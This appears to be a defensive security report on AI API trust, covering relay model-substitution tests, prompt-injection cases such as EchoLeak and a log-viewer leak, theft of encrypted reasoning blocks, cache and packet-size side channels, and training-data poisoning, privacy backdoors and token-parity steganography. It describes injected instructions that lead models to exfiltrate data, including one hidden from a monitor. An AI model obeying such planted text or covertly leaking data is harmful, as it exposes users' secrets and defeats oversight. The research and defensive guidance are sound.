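The crudest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could often name their family and developer, but gave correct details, such as their size, less than 5 per cent of the time. A relay can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to give a different name.

A fingerprint test instead uses questions that different models answer in characteristic ways. Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a tool that converts the answers into a point in a mathematical space and finds the nearest known model. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular relays. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model but were unusually far from it.

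Two relays sold a "GPT-5" that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model, and one of them charged the full official price. But four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a newer or more expensive model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Those relays may have used whatever accounts they had, or LLMmap may have confused closely related models.

In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, about one of the 11 failures would be a mistake, though the trial covered only three kinds of substitution. The researchers chose the relays for their popularity and range of models, so the 46 per cent failure rate is not an estimate for the whole market.

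An endpoint can pass a fingerprint test even when the service has been altered. All three relays passed for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 84 per cent through Google and 37 per cent through the relays. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have run the real model but limited its reasoning to save money.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

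*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that needs no library of fingerprints. The customer sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. Models choose words partly at random, so two answers from the same model usually differ. A difference between the two sets matters only if it is larger than this ordinary variation.

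Their preferred statistic counts matching tokens. For any two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token. Let *A* be the average count for pairs of answers from the trusted copy, *B* the average for pairs from the endpoint, and *C* the average for pairs with one answer from each. The statistic is

*D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*.

If the same model produced both sets, the three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero. If the endpoint runs something else, the mixed pairs match less often, so *C* falls and *D* rises.

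For a prompt with a one-word answer, the trusted copy might answer "bank" three times and "firm" once, while the endpoint answers "firm" three times and "bank" once. Within each set, three of the six possible pairs match, so *A* and *B* are both 0.5. Of the 16 pairs with one answer from each set, six match, so *C* is 0.375 and *D* is 0.25.

To see whether 0.25 is unusual, the customer can pool the eight answers, divide them into two groups of four in every possible way, and recalculate *D* each time. There are 70 ways to do this, and 34 of them give 0.25 or more, so a gap this large would appear about half the time even if nothing were wrong. With 40 answers from each side in the same proportions, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in 50,000 tries.

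In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each side. They set the threshold so that an honest endpoint would fail 5 per cent of the time. The test detected altered models a median of 77.4 per cent of the time. Many of the alterations were subtle, such as quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory.

If a company tests 100 endpoints and ten of them serve an altered model, these error rates would produce about eight correct alarms and four or five false ones, so more than a third of the flagged endpoints would be unaltered. Retesting the flagged endpoints with fresh answers would probably clear all the unaltered ones, but only about six of the ten altered ones would fail both tests. Retesting also clears only false alarms that come from chance. An honest host whose software always rounds numbers differently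 could fail every time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, using a stricter threshold, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The endpoints belonged to established companies such as Amazon and Perplexity, so cost-saving changes or software errors seem more likely explanations than outright fraud.

### Comparing token probabilities

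Some providers return the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates for each token. A customer with its own copy of the weights can run the same text through it and compare the results. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software-only method they examined, because the probabilities are very sensitive to changes in the weights.

But the test works only if the provider returns the probabilities, and not all providers do. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 per token, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none. A dishonest provider can defeat the test by withholding them.

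Unaltered copies of a model can also give slightly different probabilities on two machines, because different processors and software round numbers differently. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Cai and colleagues had models always choose the most likely token, which should remove the randomness, but across 100 prompts the commercial services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

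*DiFR* (2025) describes a way to avoid much of this noise. The customer runs their copy of the model with the provider's random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, so the two answers should match except for differences caused by rounding. But this requires the provider's cooperation, which a dishonest relay is unlikely to give.

### Catching a relay that cheats some of the time

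A provider can make substitution harder to detect by replacing only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues took 20 per cent of the answers from a quantised model, the two-sample test did about as well as chance.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that is harder for a provider to notice. For each prompt, the customer gets one answer from the endpoint and about 100 from its own copy of the promised model, then ranks the endpoint's answer among them by how likely its tokens are. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Ranks that bunch together across prompts suggest a different model.

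*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the difference between a few strange answers and a change that affects all of them. Honest hosts use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the wording is. These differences tend to shift every answer, whereas a host that occasionally substitutes another model produces individual answers that look wrong for the promised one.

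The customer runs each answer through its own copy of the model and measures how surprising the tokens are. A token's surprise is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave it. Each answer then gets the score

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

A typical answer scores near zero, and a score above 3 is very unusual. The customer adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores average about zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. The customer then counts the answers that still score above 3.

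To check for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, the test used 200 ordinary requests and flagged an endpoint if more than five answers scored above 3. Endpoints run by honest hosts failed at most 0.2 per cent of the time. Mei and colleagues then simulated a host that used the previous Qwen release for 10 per cent of requests. The test caught it 69 per cent of the time with 200 requests and 93 per cent with 400. On short answers, the two-sample and ranking tests never caught a 10 per cent substitution once the researchers had adjusted them to tolerate the same variation from honest hosts.

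The chance of detection with 200 requests depends heavily on the substitute:

| Model used in place of Qwen3.8-27B | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

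The last two rows are for the same older model run by different companies, so how a host runs a substitute model can make it almost undetectable.

The customer also has to decide which changes count as legitimate. Some hosts use penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself. When Mei and colleagues left those penalties out of their list of acceptable settings, the short-answer version of the test flagged the developer's own endpoint 27 per cent of the time. Even with the full list, it usually flagged a host that openly adds its own standing instructions. That flag is useful to a customer who wants an unaltered service, but misleading to one who only wants to know whether the weights are genuine.

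### Testing closed models

Customers cannot check a closed model such as GPT or Claude against their own copy, because the developer does not release the weights. The best reference is the developer's own API. But the developer may update the model between tests. An honest relay would then appear to have changed, or a relay still serving last month's version would look dishonest.

Wu and colleagues therefore collected new answers from the official service for each round of their tests on relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They used questions that the real models usually got right and cheaper ones often got wrong. Seven of ten low-priced relays differed from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of ten that charged the official price or more. This difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues found that price did not predict accuracy.

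When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. One relay had matched the official Astra in the first round. In the second, some of its answers to a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature were correct, while others said the prize had not yet been awarded. Part of its traffic may have been going to an older model.

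The questions were much less effective at detecting substitution by a closely related model. In simulations, they flagged the substitution only 4 per cent of the time when a quarter of Astra's answers were replaced with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, and 78 per cent of the time when half were replaced.

For identical requests, five relays billed for between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. A relay may be adding long hidden instructions to every prompt or inflating its counts, and the customer cannot tell which from the bill.

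### Endpoints that recognise a test

A relay can send well-known test questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. It can also leave a new account's first requests unaltered, like the relay that waited for 50 requests before attacking. Wu and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a method that trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

A customer can make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on its ordinary work, with confidential details changed, and spreading them over several weeks and accounts. That is better than running a public benchmark once, but it still covers only the times, accounts and kinds of request that the customer tries.

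Liu and colleagues propose that model providers cryptographically sign their tool calls so that customers can detect any change made in transit. They found no major provider that did this. Remote attestation could give customers evidence about the software and weights in use, but the provider would have to support it.

### The right model with an extra reader

Even if an endpoint serves the genuine model, a customer's prompts may not be private, because a relay between the customer and the provider can copy a prompt and still return the model's answer unaltered. Having the provider sign its answers would not help either, because the relay reads the prompt before there is an answer to sign.

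The hosts that forwarded requests to MiniMax could have passed a test of the model's identity for the same reason.

A relay operator that wants to sell its logs has a reason to serve the real model, because answers from GPT-6 Astra are worth more as training data than answers from a cheap imitation. The relay that passes every test may therefore also hold the most valuable collection of its customers' prompts.

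## Which flaws expose data when nobody has planted a back door?

A prompt can reach a stranger even when every firm that handles it is honest and the endpoint serves the right model. The cause may be a programming mistake or a feature that works as designed but leaks information. The harm to the customer can be as bad as from a back door. The main difference is that an honest vendor will usually fix a mistake once somebody reports it.

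### Instructions hidden in company files

A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's question and any documents as one long sequence of tokens. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from material to read. An outsider can therefore write instructions into a web page, a file or an email, and a model that reads it may follow them. This attack is called prompt injection, and it is most dangerous in assistants that can search a company's private files.

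EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security published in June 2025, is the best-known case. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email, documents and chats. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions worded as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. The instructions took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email along with company documents. Copilot then took sensitive text from those documents and put it into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the text out through a Microsoft service that the browser was set to trust.

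The employee did not have to click on anything, or even open the email. Anyone who could email an employee could have tried the attack, but could not choose when Copilot would pick up the message. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The company fixed it on its own servers before Aim published, and said it knew of no affected customers.

A customer could in principle have found EchoLeak by emailing itself harmless instructions and watching for a visit to its own web server. But Aim had to get past several of Microsoft's protections, which few customers would have had the time or skill to do. Zero data retention (ZDR) would not have helped, because the text leaked while Copilot was answering.

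Microsoft closed that route, but prompt injection remains unsolved. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the defences' inventors had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The inventors had generally tested against a fixed list of attacks, which a real attacker has no reason to stick to.

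Models have become harder to fool. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser succeeded about 1 per cent of the time in its own tests, which it said was still a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attacker who sends 300 malicious emails has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

A more robust approach is to limit what a fooled model can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted documents but cannot use any tools. Ordinary code runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the company's rules before sending anything. A malicious email can still cause a wrong answer, but it cannot add a step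 that sends a file to a stranger. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for the same kind of agent without the protection.

Customers of a hosted assistant usually can't rebuild it this way, but they can check what it can reach. The software developer Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text written by outsiders, and some way of sending data out. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. Egress control, which limits the outside addresses a system may contact, often removes the third. Customers can then place a test file with harmless instructions and a canary link where the assistant will find it. A visit to the link shows that the assistant is vulnerable, but the absence of a visit shows only that it resisted one wording of one attack.

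### When a developer opens the log

A malicious answer that an application blocks can still expose data if another program displays it later. *OpenAI API Logs*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes such a flaw in the web page where developers review their applications' past conversations with OpenAI's models. PromptArmor built a mock application like those banks use to verify customers' identities. It combined a customer's personal details with material from the internet, including one source that contained a prompt injection.

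As in EchoLeak, the model put private data into the address of an image. The application detected that the answer was malicious, withheld it from the user and flagged the conversation for review. When a developer opened the log to investigate, OpenAI's page loaded the image and sent the data to the attacker.

The attacker only had to plant text in a source the application would read and wait for someone to open the log. Several of OpenAI's preview tools for testing new assistants had the same weakness.

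PromptArmor reported the flaw in November 2025 through Bugcrowd, which screens such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd closed the report in December as "not applicable", and OpenAI learned of the problem only after PromptArmor published it. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI reopened the report and indicated that a fix was under way.

A customer could have found this flaw fairly easily, and can still check whether the fix works. A developer gets a test application to produce an answer containing the address of an image on the company's own server, then opens the answer in the log viewer. If the server records a request for the image, the viewer loads outside images. The same test works on the company's gateway, its support desk and any other program that displays stored answers. Such programs should show answers as plain text. Turning off response storage should also help, since there would be no logged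 answer to open.

### Hidden reasoning that other people could read

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers withhold this text, largely to stop competitors from training models on it. But the model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, and some services don't store conversations. The provider therefore sends the reasoning in an encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) receive these blocks too, so their records may contain a lot of text they cannot read.

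In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green tested encrypted reasoning blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that both companies accepted a block from one account in a conversation on another. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green (2026) concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers. In one test, a model on the first account reasoned about a social security number, and the same number appeared in an answer on the second account. Green could not extract secrets reliably, though, and called the project mostly disappointing.

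Three months later, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed how to read the blocks at scale. The strongest models refused to reveal their reasoning, but cheaper models from the same provider could also decrypt it and were easier to prompt into revealing it. The method worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, except for Anthropic's Fable 5, whose blocks no other Claude model accepted.

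To find out whether this put real people's data at risk, the researchers collected 6,708 agent sessions that users had published on GitHub and Hugging Face. They decoded 315,320 blocks and had an AI model label anything sensitive. The blocks contained 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. Some of these came from benchmark runs, which often use invented people, but the genuine sessions alone contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and seven private keys. Only 0.3 per cent of the blocks held anything sensitive, but sessions averaged about 47 blocks, and 4.9 per cent of sessions leaked at least one item.

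Of the 704 sensitive items recovered from genuine sessions, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation, where anyone could have collected them without decrypting anything. The other 64 are more troubling, because a careful user may have deleted the visible copies before publishing. Asking the agent to clean up a session could make the problem worse, because the model sometimes listed the secrets in its hidden reasoning while working out what to remove.

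The researchers had no original text to compare with the decoded blocks, but they could compare lengths because providers bill for reasoning by the token. In a companion article, Panfilov and colleagues report that 82 to 89 per cent of the decoded texts, depending on the provider, came within 5 per cent of the billed length. This makes it unlikely that those texts were wholly invented, though it does not prove that every word is right.

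The blocks could also carry prompt injections. In one demonstration, the researchers planted an instruction in a block and added the block to an unrelated conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. When asked for a program to edit a presentation, the model wrote one that also uploaded the presentation to an outside server. A monitor that read only the visible conversation would have missed the instruction.

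An attacker with an ordinary API account and a copy of the block could read someone else's reasoning. Some copies were in published sessions, and others could have come from a shared log or a dishonest relay. A customer could not have found the leaked secrets by inspecting its own blocks, but it could have found the weakness by moving blocks between two of its own accounts, as Green did in a weekend. Few customers would have thought to try this.

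#### How the providers responded

When Green first reported that blocks could be replayed, the providers did not acknowledge any security implications, according to the paper by Panfilov and colleagues. Green gives a slightly different account, in which Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. OpenAI, by Green's account, called the report unreproducible, and Green sent the necessary scripts too late. After the second report, every provider acknowledged the problem, and the researchers could no longer make their attacks work.

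OpenAI's first fix was incomplete. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) reports that in August the security firm Xint found another way to extract the reasoning, and that OpenAI deployed a further fix on October 23. Xint demonstrated the flaw on reasoning from its own made-up puzzles, so its test does not show that other users' old blocks were still readable.

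Others were using a similar method before the August paper came out. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). OpenAI blamed a core part of the activity on people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer, but published no technical evidence.

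The campaign's aim was apparently to copy the models' abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators did not break its encryption or get direct access to stored conversations. That is reassuring about OpenAI's own servers, but it doesn't cover blocks that customers had published themselves. A thief could have decoded those using only requests to a cheap model, which the monitoring around the strongest models might not have detected.

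OpenAI has since tied each block of reasoning more closely to its conversation, and its API now drops the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. The reported attacks no longer work, but the model still has to read its own earlier reasoning, so a new attack could still make it repeat that text.

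A company should search its code repositories, shared folders and gateway logs for encrypted reasoning blocks and remove them before sharing any transcript, because redacting the visible text is not enough. If it has already shared a transcript containing these blocks, it should assume that someone has read any secrets the agent handled, and replace those secrets. It should also avoid resuming an agent session from a stranger.

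### Response times from a shared cache

Providers cache prompts, which speeds up responses to later prompts that begin the same way. If customers share a cache, a fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching by comparing response times for new prompts with those for prompts they had already sent. Eight providers showed signs of caching, and at seven of them, including OpenAI, one user's prompt could speed up the response to another's. After the researchers reported the results in October 2024, at least five providers made changes, such as separating different organisations' caches or documenting how the cache worked. OpenAI now states in its documentation that organisations do not share caches.

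Any customer of the same provider could have exploited the flaw, but only to confirm a guess. The guess has to match the cached text from the first token, so an attacker would need to know the other company's standing instructions before testing a guess about the document that followed them. Each guess also enters the cache, so the attacker can't reliably measure the same text twice. Someone who already had most of a standard contract might have been able to check which of ten companies it named. Recovering an unknown contract word by word would have been far harder, and Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate it.

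A customer can run this check itself with accounts in two separate organisations. It sends a long random text from the first account. From the second, it sends the same text and another random text of equal length that nobody has sent before, and records which gets the faster response. It then repeats this with new texts. If the organisations do not share a cache, each text should win about half the time. If the repeated text wins 75 times out of 100, the probability of a result that lopsided by chance is

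*P*(*X* ≥ 75) = Σ C(100, *k*) / 2¹⁰⁰, summed over *k* = 75 to 100,

which is about 3 in 10 million. The order of the two requests should vary at random, so that a busy server does not favour one of them. A result near 50 is reassuring but weaker evidence, because the requests may have gone to different machines with separate caches.

A provider can fix this completely by giving each customer a separate cache, though this slows the service somewhat. Companies that run their own models should consider doing the same for departments that must not see each other's work. vLLM, a program for serving models, has a setting for this.

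### What packet sizes reveal

An attacker outside the provider's customer base can also learn something from the encrypted traffic itself. TLS hides the words but not their length:

encrypted size ≈ text size + a roughly fixed overhead.

This matters for AI services because most of them stream the answer, sending each word or group of words as the model produces it. An observer sees the sizes and timing of a long series of packets, and these patterns vary somewhat by topic.

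In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published a version of this attack called Whisper Leak. They trained a program to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from about 11,700 unrelated questions, using only packet sizes and timings. For many of the 28 models they tested, which came from various providers, the program scored above 98 per cent on a standard measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

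They also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the target topic, the program could catch 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations for many models, without any false alarms. The false-alarm result is uncertain because it is based on a fairly small sample. Even if none of the 11,700 unrelated questions triggered an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 3/11,700, or about 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 conversations. In the same number of conversations, the program would catch at most 0.2 real ones on average. An observer might therefore do much worse in practice than in the test, although a government with plenty of traffic to train on might do better.

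The observer has to be someone who can watch the traffic, such as an internet provider, a government with access to its network, or a person on the same office or café Wi-Fi. They learn the probable topic of a conversation but not the text. Revealing even the topic could harm a law firm working on a secret merger.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had added protections by the time Microsoft published. OpenAI adds random filler to each piece of a streamed answer, so packet size reveals less about word length. Microsoft's researchers tested padding, grouping several words together and adding fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it entirely.

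A customer could have spotted the basic problem by recording its own traffic and comparing packet sizes with the words in the answer. This is still a good check for a provider that has announced no fix. Developers who use OpenAI's API should also check that nobody has turned off the filler to save bandwidth, which a setting allows. For sensitive work, a customer can turn off streaming and receive the whole answer at once. An observer then learns the answer's total length and how long it took, but not the pattern of individual words.

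### A database with no password

The most ordinary of these flaws took no knowledge of AI to exploit. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they found it "within minutes" of starting to look. The database contained a significant volume of chat history, secret keys and internal operating records. A visitor could have taken full control of it and copied, changed or deleted data.

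Anyone on the internet could have done this. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz contacted the company, but Wiz's discovery does not show whether someone else had already copied the chats. Wiz found the database quickly, so it would not be surprising if someone had.

People who worry about DeepSeek tend to focus on the Chinese state, which would not have needed any legal power to demand those chats while the database was open. Companies in every country make this mistake, and it is not evidence of a deliberate back door. A leaked credential at Together AI, an American provider, had much the same effect on its customers.

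A customer could have discovered the open database only by probing DeepSeek's servers, which may be illegal without permission. The lawful alternative is to ask a provider whether an outside firm regularly scans its internet-facing systems, and to read that firm's latest findings. Canary credentials in prompts might have revealed a theft if the thief tried to use them. Neither check would have protected text already in the database, so keeping passwords and other secrets out of prompts is the more dependable precaution.

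## How could a model's weights be made to leak data?

EchoLeak and DeepSeek's open database were accidents, but somebody could also train a model to leak data on purpose. A model with a trained back door behaves normally unless its trigger is present. The trigger can be a secret phrase, like the "invoice reset code:" in Red Hat's example, a date, a combination of everyday words, or the presence of a particular tool. Anyone who tests the model without the trigger will see only the normal behaviour.

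An attacker usually installs a back door by training the model on a mix of two kinds of examples. Those containing the trigger show the hidden behaviour, and the rest show ordinary helpful answers. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both.

A model's weights can't open a network connection, so a back door in them needs something else to carry the data out. Researchers have tried three carriers: the weights of a model that a customer has trained further, the wording of the model's answers, and tools that can reach a network.

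### Who could insert a back door?

The developer could most easily train a model to leak data, because it chooses the training data and can check the result before release. Suppliers of training data could also do it, including contractors who write sample conversations and anyone whose web pages the developer collects. Someone else could fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) and republish it as an improved version for doctors or programmers. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of back doors in AI agents, considers attackers who work through shared datasets, crowdsourced fine-tuning and ready-trained models.

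An intruder could alter a finished model on a server or a download site. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an overview from the security vendor TrendAI, describes attackers who edit the weights directly, without retraining. The host of a model could also load altered weights.

Some of these people would gain more from a back door than others. A firm that runs the model already receives every prompt in readable form, so it has little need for a back door to get them. A back door is more useful to someone who otherwise sees nothing, such as a data supplier or the developer of an open-weight model that runs on other people's machines. But even a host might want one in a model with tools, such as a coding agent, which can reach files and passwords on the customer's computers that never appear in a prompt.

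### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a model's training data, which would make large models very hard to tamper with. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

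The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents at random through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and runs with different amounts of clean data.

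One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

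The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion, so the malicious share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent.

Earlier work assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent of the data, which for the same model would be about 155,000 documents of this length. Hardly anyone could plant that many, but plenty of people could publish 250 web pages. They would still have to get those pages into the developer's dataset.

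The number of malicious examples also mattered more than their share when the team tried other behaviours. In one test, a model with 6.9 billion parameters switched from English to German after the trigger. In another, the team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that the models would normally refuse.

None of these back doors leaked data, and producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could choose. To steal a password, a model has to recognise it, then encode it or pass it to a tool, while still answering the user's question. The experiment does not show that 250 documents would teach all of that, and its largest model was small by current standards. When Souly and colleagues continued training the German-switching model on clean data, the back door slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had installed it. Commercial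 developers do a great deal of further training before release, so some back doors planted this early might not survive. The experiment makes a malicious data supplier much more plausible, but it provides little evidence of how well one could steal data.

### Keeping a customer's fine-tuning data

Companies often fine-tune a published model on their own records, such as past support emails or legal questions. A dishonest developer could prepare the model to store those records. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) built "data traps" that copy individual training examples into the weights.

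A trap starts from a simple property of training. One unit in a network multiplies its input *x* by weights *w*, adds a number *b*, and passes on the result only if it is positive. Suppose the unit responds to just one example. Training then changes *w* by −*ηgx* and *b* by −*ηg*, where *η* is the step size and *g* measures how much the unit's output affects the error. Dividing one change by the other gives

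(change in *w*) / (change in *b*) = *x*.

The attacker made the original weights and can recover the training example by comparing them with the fine-tuned weights. Later examples would normally overwrite the copy, but Feng and Tramèr made the first change so large that the unit never responds again, which preserves the copy until training ends. In theory, if the model sorts its input into *C* categories, the unit shuts off as intended with probability 1 − 1/*C*, which is 98 per cent for 50 categories.

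Feng and Tramèr tried this on an image model, ViT, and a text model, BERT, and recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples. The recovered photographs were grey but recognisable, and some of the sentences were almost perfect. However, the traps made the models less accurate, and traps that failed to close could ruin a model. The researchers reported results only from runs in which the model still worked.

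The attacker also needs the fine-tuned weights, which a company has no reason to share unless it publishes its model. Feng and Tramèr recovered a training example without the weights, but only from a small image model, using just under 10,000 queries and inputs that an ordinary chat service would not accept. The ViT and BERT models in their experiments were also much smaller than today's chat models and only assigned labels. This attack therefore seems fairly unlikely against a company that fine-tunes a chat model and keeps it private.

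A different paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), finds a similar danger in models that write text. As a partial remedy, it suggests that developers publish a checksum, a short code computed from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. A checksum would expose a tampered copy uploaded under a trusted name, but not a back door that the developer put in the original.

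### Asking the model to repeat its training questions

In a later attack, the attacker can extract data just by sending the model messages. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. A developer trains a model to repeat the questions from its training data whenever it receives a secret instruction, then publishes the model. After a customer fine-tunes it on private questions and answers, the same instruction makes it repeat the customer's questions. If the customer offers the fine-tuned model to the public, the developer can send the instruction and collect those questions.

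The team used four models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. For the customer's data, they used two public datasets of 5,000 examples each. In realistic conditions, they recovered up to 76.3 per cent of the questions word for word. This rose to 94.9 per cent for the largest model when they already knew the questions' opening words.

Some of this leakage is ordinary memorisation, which happens without any back door. In one comparison, an unaltered Qwen model with 7 billion parameters leaked 9.1 per cent of the questions, and the version with a back door leaked 39.6 per cent. The back door did not make the models worse at general tasks, so a customer would have seen no drop in quality.

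The attack recovers only the questions, but these can easily be more sensitive than the answers. A law firm's question, for example, may name the client and describe the dispute.

The attacker has to send a lot of requests. Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,000 answers for each likely opening word, so testing 50 words would take 100,000 answers. A company that limits requests and watches for repetitive ones would have a reasonable chance of noticing the attack.

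The attack also relies on training the model to predict the customer's questions as well as the answers, which several popular fine-tuning programs, including Hugging Face's TRL, do by default. Training only on the answers should remove most of what the attack depends on, and is free to set up. The defences the team did test worked less well. Training for longer could make the leak worse, and adding random noise during training reduced the leak but made the model much less useful. A customer could try asking the model for its training data in various ways, but this failed when the secret instruction was a string of nonsense.

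Both attacks target the data a company uses for fine-tuning, not the prompts it sends afterwards. They add little risk for a company that fine-tunes through a hosted service, because the host already has its data.

### Hiding a secret in ordinary sentences

A model could also leak part of a prompt through its choice of words. This is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, to do this.

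Every token in a model's vocabulary has an identification number. In this scheme, an even number stands for 0 and an odd number for 1. To send 0110, the model picks a token with an even number, then two with odd numbers, then another with an even one. A sentence can usually continue in several reasonable ways, so the model can often find a suitable token with an even or odd number, as required. Thirty-two tokens carry 32 bits, enough for a four-letter secret. An attacker who knows the scheme can read the secret from the answer alone.

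Llama's answers carried the whole secret correctly 87.4 per cent of the time, and Ministral's 78.0 per cent. The paper's abstract describes the 87.4 per cent figure as a result for "held-out prompts", but the detailed results show that it comes from training prompts combined with new secrets. When both the prompts and the secrets were new, the rates were 56.1 per cent for Llama and 59.7 per cent for Ministral. An attacker would rarely know the victim's prompts in advance, so these lower figures are a better guide to real attacks.

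Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, repeated the scheme with secrets that the models had not seen in training. The share of secrets recovered exactly ranged from 9 per cent for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to 75 per cent for a fully retrained Ministral 8B. The large model had far fewer training examples, so its low score doesn't show that large models are safer. The researchers also designed a variant that sorts tokens by their position in the model's internal map of the vocabulary instead of by number. This variant raised the large model's score to 19 per cent and made the message harder for outsiders to decode.

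Meier and colleagues' models had other weaknesses. When the researchers told reviewers that some answers might come from an altered model, the reviewers classified about 80 per cent of individual answers correctly, helped by odd spellings and capital letters. Llama's performance on two general tests fell by 11.3 per cent, and both models became noticeably worse at following precise instructions. The secret also had to be in a labelled place in the prompt. When the researchers put it inside longer text, the share of correct bits fell from 96 to 71 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

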